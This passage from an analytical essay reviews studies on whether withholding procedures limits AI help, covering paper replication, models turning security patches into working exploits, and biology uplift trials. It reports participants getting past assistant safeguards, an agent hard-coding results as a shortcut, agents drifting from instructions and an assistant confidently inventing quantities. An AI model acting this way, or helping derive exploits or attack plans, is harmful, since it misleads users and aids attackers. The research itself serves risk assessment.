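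They measured the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovered:

recovered fraction = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

For example, if the old record was 10 minutes and the new one was 8, an agent that managed 9 recovered half of the improvement. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table gives the average for each kind of hint across the five search methods the team tried.

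| Model | Pseudocode | Ordinary description | Short paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% |

For o3-mini, pseudocode was about 2.5 times as useful as the short paper. This is close to the rough ratio from *RECLAIM*, though the two aren't strictly comparable because one measures recovered speed-up and the other measures chance of success. For the other three models, pseudocode gave little or no advantage over the short paper, apparently because they couldn't do much with either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, produced a lot of code that crashed.

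A withholding ratio near 1 can mean either that an assistant is good enough not to need the procedure or that it is too weak to benefit from it. Only the first is alarming, and distinguishing the two requires the success rates. The ratio may also rise before it falls. As assistants improve from useless to mediocre, they may learn to follow procedures before they learn to derive them, so withholding a procedure would temporarily have more effect than it used to.

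Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini work through the records in order, building on its own previous program each time and with all three hints available. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. The models they tested were from early 2025, and the one large public test with newer models measured whether they could find improvements for themselves. In that test, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the same competition in 2026, for up to eight days per run. It reported that agents in its previous experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, but this is little evidence of how well current models would use a description of somebody else's.

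*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) compared performance with and without code outside machine learning, using 39 social-science studies that human researchers had already repeated on new data. It measured how often an agent agreed with the humans about which findings held up. With the code, a GPT-5 agent agreed in 77% of cases in the main test, compared with about half expected from guessing. When it had only the data and had to write the analysis itself, it agreed less often, even though it spent longer exploring the data and so planned the analysis in more detail. Small departures from the original method changed some verdicts. Such failures are easy to miss because the program still runs and produces a plausible answer.

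### Ideas that are new to the agent

All these tests use ideas that human researchers had already published, and in many cases the agents could have read about them during training. No experiment can test agents on a principle that an answerer supplies from a field with no literature, but a few give some evidence about what happens as ideas become less familiar.

One of the speed records relied on a software tool released in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents an article explaining the tool, with examples, the agents did slightly worse than before, and o3-mini's recovered fraction fell from 10% to 6%. This is weak evidence because it covers only one tool and two old models, but it suggests that models can be worse at using an idea they have just read about than one they learned in training.

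*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from stronger models. It introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers from 1990 to 2026. In each task, an agent has an hour on a small share of a graphics processor to reproduce one results figure that has been removed from a paper. Another AI system scored the results, giving credit for testing the paper's claim honestly as well as for drawing a similar figure. Every agent, including those running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored lower on more recent papers.

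Falck and colleagues can only speculate about why agents do worse on recent papers. The models' training data probably contains less about those papers. But recent papers also tend to use more computing power, so an agent with one hour has to find a much smaller experiment that still tests the claim. If unfamiliarity is the reason, the success rates for known ideas overstate how well agents would do with new ones, whereas if it is computing power, the trend has little to do with novelty. The scores are also somewhat unreliable, since the AI judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the correlation among the experts themselves was only 0.30, and the team had deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed.

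The project's main purpose was to train an agent to do better, and it succeeded with fairly modest resources. Falck and colleagues took an open-weight model of 27 billion parameters, trained it on 242 of the tasks, and let it direct GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. They called this agent Faraday. On the remaining tasks, drawn from AI papers in other sciences, it scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times did not close the gap.

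Much of the improvement seems to have come from better research habits. In one task, the agent had to show that a game-playing program could reuse skills it had learned earlier. Claude wrote the skills in by hand, skipping the learning that the experiment was about, while Faraday made the program learn them. Agents that take such shortcuts could probably be better at working out procedures, and a few hundred practice tasks may be enough to correct some of this weakness.

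### What the papers leave out

Unfamiliar ideas also lack the context that makes ordinary papers usable. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build an agent to recover a paper's tacit knowledge, which they define as the decisions nobody could make correctly from the paper alone. They divide this knowledge into three kinds, based on what an agent needs to recover it.

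Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they expect readers to know earlier work, such as a component borrowed almost unchanged from another group. An agent can recover it from the code for the papers they cite. Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for when something is going wrong, and the agent gets at it by running its program, reading the errors and trying again. Collective knowledge is the set of habits a whole field shares, such as the usual way to prepare a data set. The agent has to compare many implementations by different groups to find them.

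The agent collects all three, and on 40 recent papers its programs came within about 10% of the official ones' performance on average. That is impressive, though an average gap doesn't show how many of the programs succeeded. Much of what looks like derivation is also borrowing, since the agent looks for cited papers with public code, extracts the useful components, and prefers those it can reuse unchanged to those it would have to adapt.

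If a principle came from outside the existing literature, an agent would have no cited papers to borrow from and no shared habits to discover. It would have to rely on trial and error, which takes far fewer resources in software than in most other fields. But few principles would be so unfamiliar that no related work helped. A new principle may need only a few new parts, and the rest of the procedure may already be known. For example, someone who had never heard of a heat pump could still borrow the compressor, the fan and the brazing from other machines.

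### When the agent has a question but no idea

In two further experiments, agents did not receive even the principle behind the method. In one, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that had won prominent places at leading conferences. They gave an agent the data, the scoring program and the older methods that each paper aimed to beat, but not the new method, so the agent had to invent its own. Running on GPT-5, it improved on the older methods in 1 of 15 evaluations.

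In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and clearly rejected both. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

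The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when their experiments had flaws, and were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working. They also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. Two papers are too few to quantify these problems reliably.

These failures give little reason to think that principle-only release would hold such agents back. The agents were given a question rather than a principle, and they failed mostly at finding a good idea and recognising a bad one, while the engineering went well. An answerer that published only principles would supply the good idea that agents like these struggle to find, and leave out engineering they can already do.

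That may be too pessimistic, because engineering for a half-formed research plan is easier than engineering that has to reach a particular result. The agents in *RECLAIM* had the idea and a target number but still usually failed when they had to write the code themselves, although they ran on weaker models. A direct test, which nobody seems to have run yet, would repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues but give some of the agents a paragraph stating the central idea behind the unpublished results. If those agents reproduced the results, withholding the procedure would restrict very little, at least in software.

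## From security notices and patches to working exploits

Software companies have practised a form of partial release for decades. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do things its makers meant to prevent. A patch changes the program to remove the flaw, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the vulnerability. A company that fixes a vulnerability has to publish the patch because customers need it, and it usually adds a short description of the flaw. People who have a working exploit often keep it to themselves.

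Customers take time to install patches. During this "patch gap", an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and try to work out an exploit for machines that still have the flaw. So withholding the exploit protects customers only if attackers take longer to work it out than customers take to install the patch.

For a long time, turning a security notice or patch into a working exploit was often slow. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, recall that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Even making a program crash in the right place, usually an early step towards an exploit, was slow. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, estimate that a human expert needs about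 five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and much longer if nobody has published a usable demonstration.

### Exploits from Firefox and Windows patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly the company's models could do this. They took 18 recent patches to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and gave each model the changed code, without internet access or the tests that Firefox's developers had written for the fixes. Each model had three attempts at making the unpatched program crash. If it succeeded, it had three more to turn the crash into an exploit that ran code of the model's choosing. An automatic grader checked that each attack worked on the old version and failed on the new one.

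They did much the same with 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program and a short public notice. A full exploit had to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine.

The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Xiao and colleagues tested with the safeguards switched off.

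| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows: crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: full exploit | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. The Firefox fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before users received the release containing them. Microsoft's automatic patching service is probably one of the faster ways to update an organisation's computers, but it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

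If someone who already has an exploit nearly always succeeds against an unpatched machine, the withholding ratio is one divided by the model's success rate. This gives about 2.3 on Firefox and 2.6 on Windows for Mythos Preview, and 9 on Firefox for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had no successes in 21 Windows cases, so its ratio there has no exact value, but the result suggests that it is above 7. Withholding the exploit would therefore have restricted someone using Opus 4.8, the public model, several times as much as someone using Mythos Preview.

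These results call for caution for several reasons. Anthropic tested its own models with its own grader. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript component, and a real attack would also have to bypass the browser's other defences. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. The times come from the fastest of three attempts. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator could now do this "with no specialized expertise", but no such operator took part, and engineers at Anthropic built the test set-up. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

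Independent evidence supports the easier part of the claim, that a model can use a patch to produce a crash. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a publicly available model, patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. In a single run, it produced a crash for 56 of them. Including failures, each flaw took an average of 19 minutes and cost $4. The model did about as well on flaws reported after its training data ended, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. But the study counted only crashes. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows for 15 flaws without finishing an exploit, so a high crash rate is weak evidence about working attacks.

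### The same flaws at three levels of disclosure

These tests gave a model the patch every time, so they can't show how much publishing the patch helped. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied how much information the models received about the same flaws. They reproduced 100 web application vulnerabilities themselves, then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write an exploit for each from the public description alone, from the description and the patch, or from the description, the patch and the full source files that the patch had changed. A flaw counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts.

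The researchers had a working exploit for every flaw, so success with the procedure was 100% by construction. The last column gives the resulting ratios.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Withholding ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% | 7.7 and 5.0 |
| Description, patch and changed files | 21% | 34% | 4.8 and 2.9 |
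| The same, with extra code, better prompts and feedback | 68% | 72% | 1.5 and 1.4 |

The 8% probably slightly overstates how often the exploit had to be worked out, because in three of the eight successes the published description already included explicit details of how to exploit the flaw. Without those three cases, the ratio for a bare description would be nearer 19.

The researchers reached the 68% and 72% in the bottom row after tracing through each program by hand and picking out the functions that mattered, so people did some of the derivation. However, most of the earlier failures came from missing information about how the parts of a program connected, which the models had no tools to look up. A current agent can search the code by itself. The flaws dated from 2017 to 2024, so the models might also have seen some of the exploits in training.

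*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, an automated system that starts from an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It installs the affected version of the software, writes an exploit, and writes a second program to check that the exploit works. It succeeded on 428 of 841 recent vulnerabilities (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 each. All 841 became public after the training cutoffs of the two models it used, o3 and o4-mini.

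That 51% covers both flaws that already had a public exploit and flaws that didn't. Ullah and colleagues give separate figures for the 25 most common types of flaw. Across those types combined, the system succeeded on 56% of flaws with a public exploit and 43% of those without, a ratio of only 1.3. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups contain different flaws. The paper also reports that 231 of the 428 successes were on flaws with no public exploit. That would mean the system did better without a public exploit than with one, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by type.

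A smaller test in the same paper did hold the flaws constant, using 15 easy vulnerabilities that the system had reproduced every time when given full information.

| Information removed | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 15 |
| Security notice and any exploit | 11 of 15 |
| Patch | 10 of 15 |
| Everything except the description | 9 of 15 |

Withholding the exploit but publishing the patch gives a ratio of about 1.4, and withholding both gives about 1.7. Ullah and colleagues chose these cases because the system always solved them with full information, so the top row couldn't have been lower. Harder flaws might well show a larger effect. Removing the patch hurt performance about as much as removing the exploit, so for this system, knowing where the flaw was seems to have helped about as much as knowing how to exploit it.

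These ratios are far below the 12.5 from the web study, mainly because CVE-GENIE could explore the software and try things out. Progress has been so fast that a widely reported result from 2024 is already out of date. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes that result, in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly disclosed flaws, while GPT-3.5, the open-source models tested and commercial scanners exploited none.

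### Why quick feedback matters so much

Software is unusually convenient for this work because an agent can run an attack on its own copy of the program and find out within seconds whether it worked. The test harms nobody, and the agent loses almost nothing if the attack fails. When Ullah and colleagues removed the feedback loops from CVE-GENIE, so that each part had only one try, it reproduced 5 of the 15 easy flaws. Some of the removed feedback came from other models reviewing the work, so missing test results don't explain the whole drop.

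Repeated attempts help only modestly. Pu and colleagues reran the Linux flaws that their system had failed on until no new successes appeared, and the total success rate rose from 56% to 64%. If the attempts had been independent, one rerun would have raised it to about 81%. Anthropic's results also suggest that success depends heavily on the flaw. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at crashing Firefox with each of 18 patches, and it succeeded every time on 7 of them.

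Agents do much worse when they can't get a working copy of the software to practise on. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, gave three agents the source code and description for each of 80 web vulnerabilities and asked them to reproduce it, which included installing and starting the software. The best combination of agent and model succeeded on 22.5% within three tries, and no combination got the software running in more than 39% of cases. Each success cost about $2 and took about half an hour.

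An attacker can sometimes skip installing the software, because the victim has already done it, but practising on a victim's machine risks detection. The agents also had trouble writing exploits that worked. Even when Liu and colleagues told them exactly which line contained the flaw, the best combination triggered it in only 21% of cases. Its exploits ran without errors in 70% of cases, so most of those that ran did not trigger the flaw.

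Missing facts lowered the agents' success rate the most. On 12 flaws that an attacker could reach only after logging in, the agents succeeded 33–67% of the time when the researchers supplied the login and 8–50% of the time when told to log in by themselves. With no information about logging in, they solved at most one of the 12. Liu and colleagues used models from the first half of 2025 and didn't let them use a web browser, so current agents would probably do better. However, a login is specific to one system, and an agent that can't discover it by exploring may have no way to work it out.

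The software results therefore probably overstate how well an assistant could derive procedures in fields where a test takes weeks and needs equipment. But they share a big advantage with the machine-learning tests as evidence. Running finished code takes almost no skill, so the success rates mostly measure d, the chance of deriving the procedure.

### A patch is much more specific than a principle

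Programmers have known for decades the general principle that a program that doesn't check the length of its input can overwrite its own memory. That principle doesn't identify a flaw in any particular product, but a patch identifies the product, the version and often the exact lines of code. In one of CVE-GENIE's cases, the developers had also included a test for the fix that closely resembled the exploit, and the system worked from that test.

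CyberGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, shows how wide this range is. It covers 1,507 old flaws at four levels of information. At the first level, the agent gets only the program. The second adds a description of the flaw's type, cause and approximate location, the third adds a record of where the program crashed, and the fourth adds the patch. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses the description alone, on the grounds that the crash record and the patch "leak parts of the solution".

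The lowest level comes closest to principle-only release, since the agent must rely on its general knowledge of how programs go wrong. In a search of this kind across 431 open-source projects, Wang and colleagues' agents found 25 previously unreported flaws. This shows that agents can find flaws this way, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The agents also had existing code to examine, whereas a reader of an answerer's new principle might have no existing system to study.

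Success rates with a description alone have risen quickly. In 2025, the best combinations that Wang and colleagues tested scored about 20% on CyberGym. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports 54.5% for an open-weight model of 27 billion parameters, rising to 63.2% after further training on security work. Another open-weight model rose from under 10% to 51% with the same kind of training. These scores again measure crashes, and *Feyospace-v1* treats turning a flaw into a working exploit as a separate and harder test. But both models are open-weight, so nobody could withdraw this ability.

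### Attack times in practice

Attacks are arriving sooner after patches, as expected if AI has made exploits easier to derive from them, but AI is only one possible reason. Mandiant tracks the average time from a patch to the first known attack. xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page and so a fairly weak source, lists Mandiant's figures as 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. Most of that fall happened before AI agents could write exploits. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimate as minus 7 days, meaning that the first known attack came before the patch on average.

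A negative average means that attackers used many of the flaws before any patch existed. Those attackers can't have derived their exploits from patches, so withholding made no difference to them. Flaws that attackers used long before the patch can also greatly lower the average, even if most attacks come afterwards.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 23% of the newly listed flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). For the other three-quarters or so, the first known attack came after publication, so attackers could have derived an exploit from the description or patch. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing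 fell from 120 days to 80. This fits the idea that attackers are deriving exploits faster, but the dates depend on when somebody noticed an attack, and they don't show whether the attacker used AI.

Most flaws never attract a known attack. The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks in 2025. That was double the year before, but only about 0.8% of those disclosed. Attackers presumably ignore most flaws because they have little to gain from them, and making exploits easier to develop would only partly change that.

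### What defenders can do with the same speed

Defenders can use the same assistants, and many of the researchers above built their systems for defenders. An exploit is the most convincing test of whether a patch works, and it helps a company decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft publishes estimates of how likely exploitation is, and it had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Such ratings are in effect guesses at how hard it is for people to work out an exploit, and they will need revising if assistants do that work.

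AI can also write patches. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which leading agents were notably better at patching than at exploiting. But *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examines 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs and finds that just over half took a fundamentally wrong approach, although most left the program's normal functions working. A careless reviewer might therefore accept a patch that doesn't remove the flaw.

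Writing patches faster wouldn't shorten the patch gap much, because the gap begins once the patch is public. Pu and colleagues note that Linux fixes often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions that people use. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and according to VulnCheck a new US government directive calls for patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting remedy is to rewrite critical software in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw.

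Even a short delay is valuable in software security, because customers use it to install the fix. Someone who publishes a general principle but withholds the procedure may have no fix to distribute, in which case the same delay would achieve much less.

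## Trials with people planning and solving problems at a desk

Checking a biological procedure may take weeks in a laboratory, whereas an AI agent can test a software exploit within seconds by running it. Most studies of whether AI assistants help people derive biological procedures therefore involve no laboratory work. Researchers give participants questions or planning tasks and score the written answers using an answer key or an expert's judgement.

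These trials observe derivation on paper, so they provide evidence about d but not about e, the chance of carrying a procedure out.

### Small effects in 2024

The first two well-known trials found that AI help made very little difference. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research organisation RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan an attack on paper. Compared with participants who had only the internet, those with one language model did slightly worse and those with another did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions, which often refused to help.

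OpenAI avoided the refusals in its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but again neither increase was statistically significant. Trials of this size can easily miss a modest effect, so they showed only that any benefit was probably not large.

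Both results are now out of date, mainly because the models have improved so much. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 concluded that the company could no longer rule out enough uplift to require its stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

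### Novices with several assistants and plenty of time

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader trial with novices, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends, and "in silico" work happens on a computer. The trial's eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to programming and a virology design task for which participants had up to 13 hours.

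Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with assistants and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had some scientific or technical training and could program, did the coding and design tasks. Most of them did one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without assistants. The assistants included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants could use as many as they liked and compare their answers.

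Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without assistants and just over 17% with them. Accuracy therefore rose roughly three and a half times, though the assisted novices still got most of the answers wrong. The paper describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

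The 5% is not much better than guessing. In several of the sets, participants got credit only if they picked exactly the correct statements from a list. Guessing on a list of five statements would succeed about 3% of the time. These novices apparently learned very little they could use from searching the internet for an hour or more.

Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The time limits weaken this result, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 on most sets of this kind. The results for six of the eight sets also come from only ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good at using assistants, since the participants included people who had evaluated language models before.

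### Assistants that do better alone

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which several AI companies also use. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on the test, each question presents an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test's designers wanted it to cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find by searching the web. It therefore partly tests tacit knowledge, or at least the part that experts can put into words when asked.

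The first three scores in this table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from the system cards in which Anthropic describes its tests of each new model.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with assistants from 2025 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

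The Claude models in the table are newer than the assistants the novices had, so the gap between 28% and 58% is partly due to better models. But Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps with models from the same period. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. On another set, about practical biology, they scored 61% and 42%. A novice who had copied the best model's answers would have scored much higher than the novices who thought about the answers.

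About 83% of participants checked the assistants' output in some way, and about half expressed uncertainty when different assistants gave different answers. Participants who deferred more to the assistants tended to score higher. Participants were overconfident with or without assistants. When they claimed to be completely certain, those with assistants were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without.

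Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found the exact questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early, so the gap is poor evidence that people add much.

These gaps mean trials with people may understate how well an assistant can derive a procedure. Someone who wants a procedure need not understand or improve it. As agents get better at working unaided, d will depend more on the model and less on the person using it, which weakens principle-only release as a restriction.

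### A task in which everyone had the paper

The 13-hour virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which assistants didn't help. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant, with or without assistants, the published paper that described the method the task was based on. Novices with assistants scored 0.534 out of 1 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant.

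Zhang and colleagues suggest that because participants were given the paper, they only had to read it, not find it. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding published material. An assistant that helps mainly with finding literature would be far more useful for obtaining a published procedure than an unpublished one.

Other explanations are possible. Only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the version they gave to people. Refusals may also have contributed, since two of the four models that the team tested alone on the same task refused most or all of it. On one of the programming tasks, where success presumably depended more on writing working code than on finding a source, assistants raised the average score from 17% to 78%. On another programming task, both groups scored zero.

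Of these trials, this one comes closest to giving people the finished procedure. But no group tried the same task without the paper, so the result can't show how much withholding it would have hindered the participants.

The claim that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past the assistants' safeguards is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read what participants wrote and mark any sign of difficulty, and they counted anyone who didn't mention the subject as having had no trouble. The same method detected refusals by assistants in the comments of 22% of participants working without assistants, compared with 25% of those working with them. Some people worked both ways on different tasks, which may partly explain the 22%, but the coding was probably noisy. The safeguards of mid-2025 still probably stopped few of these participants, since so many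 got useful answers.

### Trained biologists writing a full protocol

Multiple-choice questions test parts of a procedure, so a person could answer most of them correctly without being able to put a whole one together. Anthropic has several times run a harder trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the original trial and its marking scheme. Graders award marks and also check for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

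Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) compares that model with two earlier ones.

| Assistant | Mean score (out of 1) | Uplift over the internet group | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32-fold | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82-fold | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97-fold | 5.8 |

Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives a score of about 0.34 for the internet group in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. People in the later trial had four days instead of two, which probably helped both groups. The groups were small, with 10 people using Opus 4.5 and 11 using only the internet.

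The trial of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had 33 entries. Twelve came from people using Mythos Preview, ten from people using Claude Opus 4.6, six from people with only the internet, and five from Mythos Preview working alone as an agent. Each person had 16 hours of working time. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The agent averaged 4.0, and its protocols scored as well as or better than the typical protocol from people using Mythos Preview.

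Anthropic shows the average marks for this trial only in a chart. One reading of the chart gives 0.64 for the Mythos Preview group and 0.37 for the internet group, but *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the internet group. The Mythos Preview group's average was therefore between 1.7 and 2.4 times the internet group's.

Marks are a poor guide to d, because a protocol that earns two-thirds of the marks but contains one fatal error doesn't work. The number of protocols without fatal errors is a better guide, and there were none. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two fatal errors. By the usual statistical conventions, zero out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. Anyone given the correct protocol could copy it out, so the withholding ratio for these biologists was probably at least 4.5, and may have been far higher.

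It could fall quickly, though. Suppose the 18 failures are equally likely and independent. An average of 4.3 failures then gives a 0.7% chance of avoiding them all, an average of 1.8 gives 15%, and an average of 0.5 gives 60%. Real failures are not independent, since a good biologist avoids many of them at once, but the pattern is the same as for the deleted functions in the AutoExperiment benchmark. The average fell from 9.6 to 4.3 in little more than a year.

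Anthropic also changed its threshold for a worrying result. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of increasing capability. In the Mythos Preview card, the threshold is 1.8. Mythos Preview's 4.3 is below the old threshold but well above the new one. The new threshold is easy to defend, because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work, and Anthropic had warned that it might revise the old one. But it is awkward that Anthropic set the threshold, revised it and judged its own model against it.

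The trial may also be too strict. Someone following a flawed protocol in a laboratory will sometimes see that a step has failed and go back to the assistant for help, but here the graders counted the error. People work out some of a procedure during the practical work, as with the discovery of frost on the first heat pump, and a desk trial can't include that.

### Teams, chemists and a plant disease

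In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe with Mythos Preview's help. Outside graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that nobody using the model produced a viable attack plan. In several cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The trial had no comparison group working without the model, so it can't show how much the model improved the plans.

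By June 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams wrote plans for an attack and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a similar exercise, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The model helped considerably, but it made arithmetic errors, and its instructions for larger-scale work still required trained chemists.

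The assistant also stated derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and the chemists could only tell which by recalculating them. Missing numbers are one of the main differences between a principle and a procedure, as they were when Smyth left a measured quantity out of his report. An assistant that invents such numbers convincingly may leave a user worse off than one that reports them as unknown.

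In one trial, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. All six teams had Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

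Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only three teams on each side, the result could easily have been chance, and a repeat in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a less striking result. Anthropic reported that the specialists scored marginally higher than the generalists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. The specialists noticed a trade-off between parts of the design, which the model had not pointed out. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

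Neither exercise included a team without the model, so the claims about how long the work would have taken without it, or whether it was possible at all, are estimates. The disease was hypothetical, so, unlike in the virus trial, nobody had published a complete solution, and the teams had to derive one from general knowledge of plants and their diseases. That is quite close to starting from a principle. However, nobody grew anything, so the graders could judge only whether the designs looked sound.

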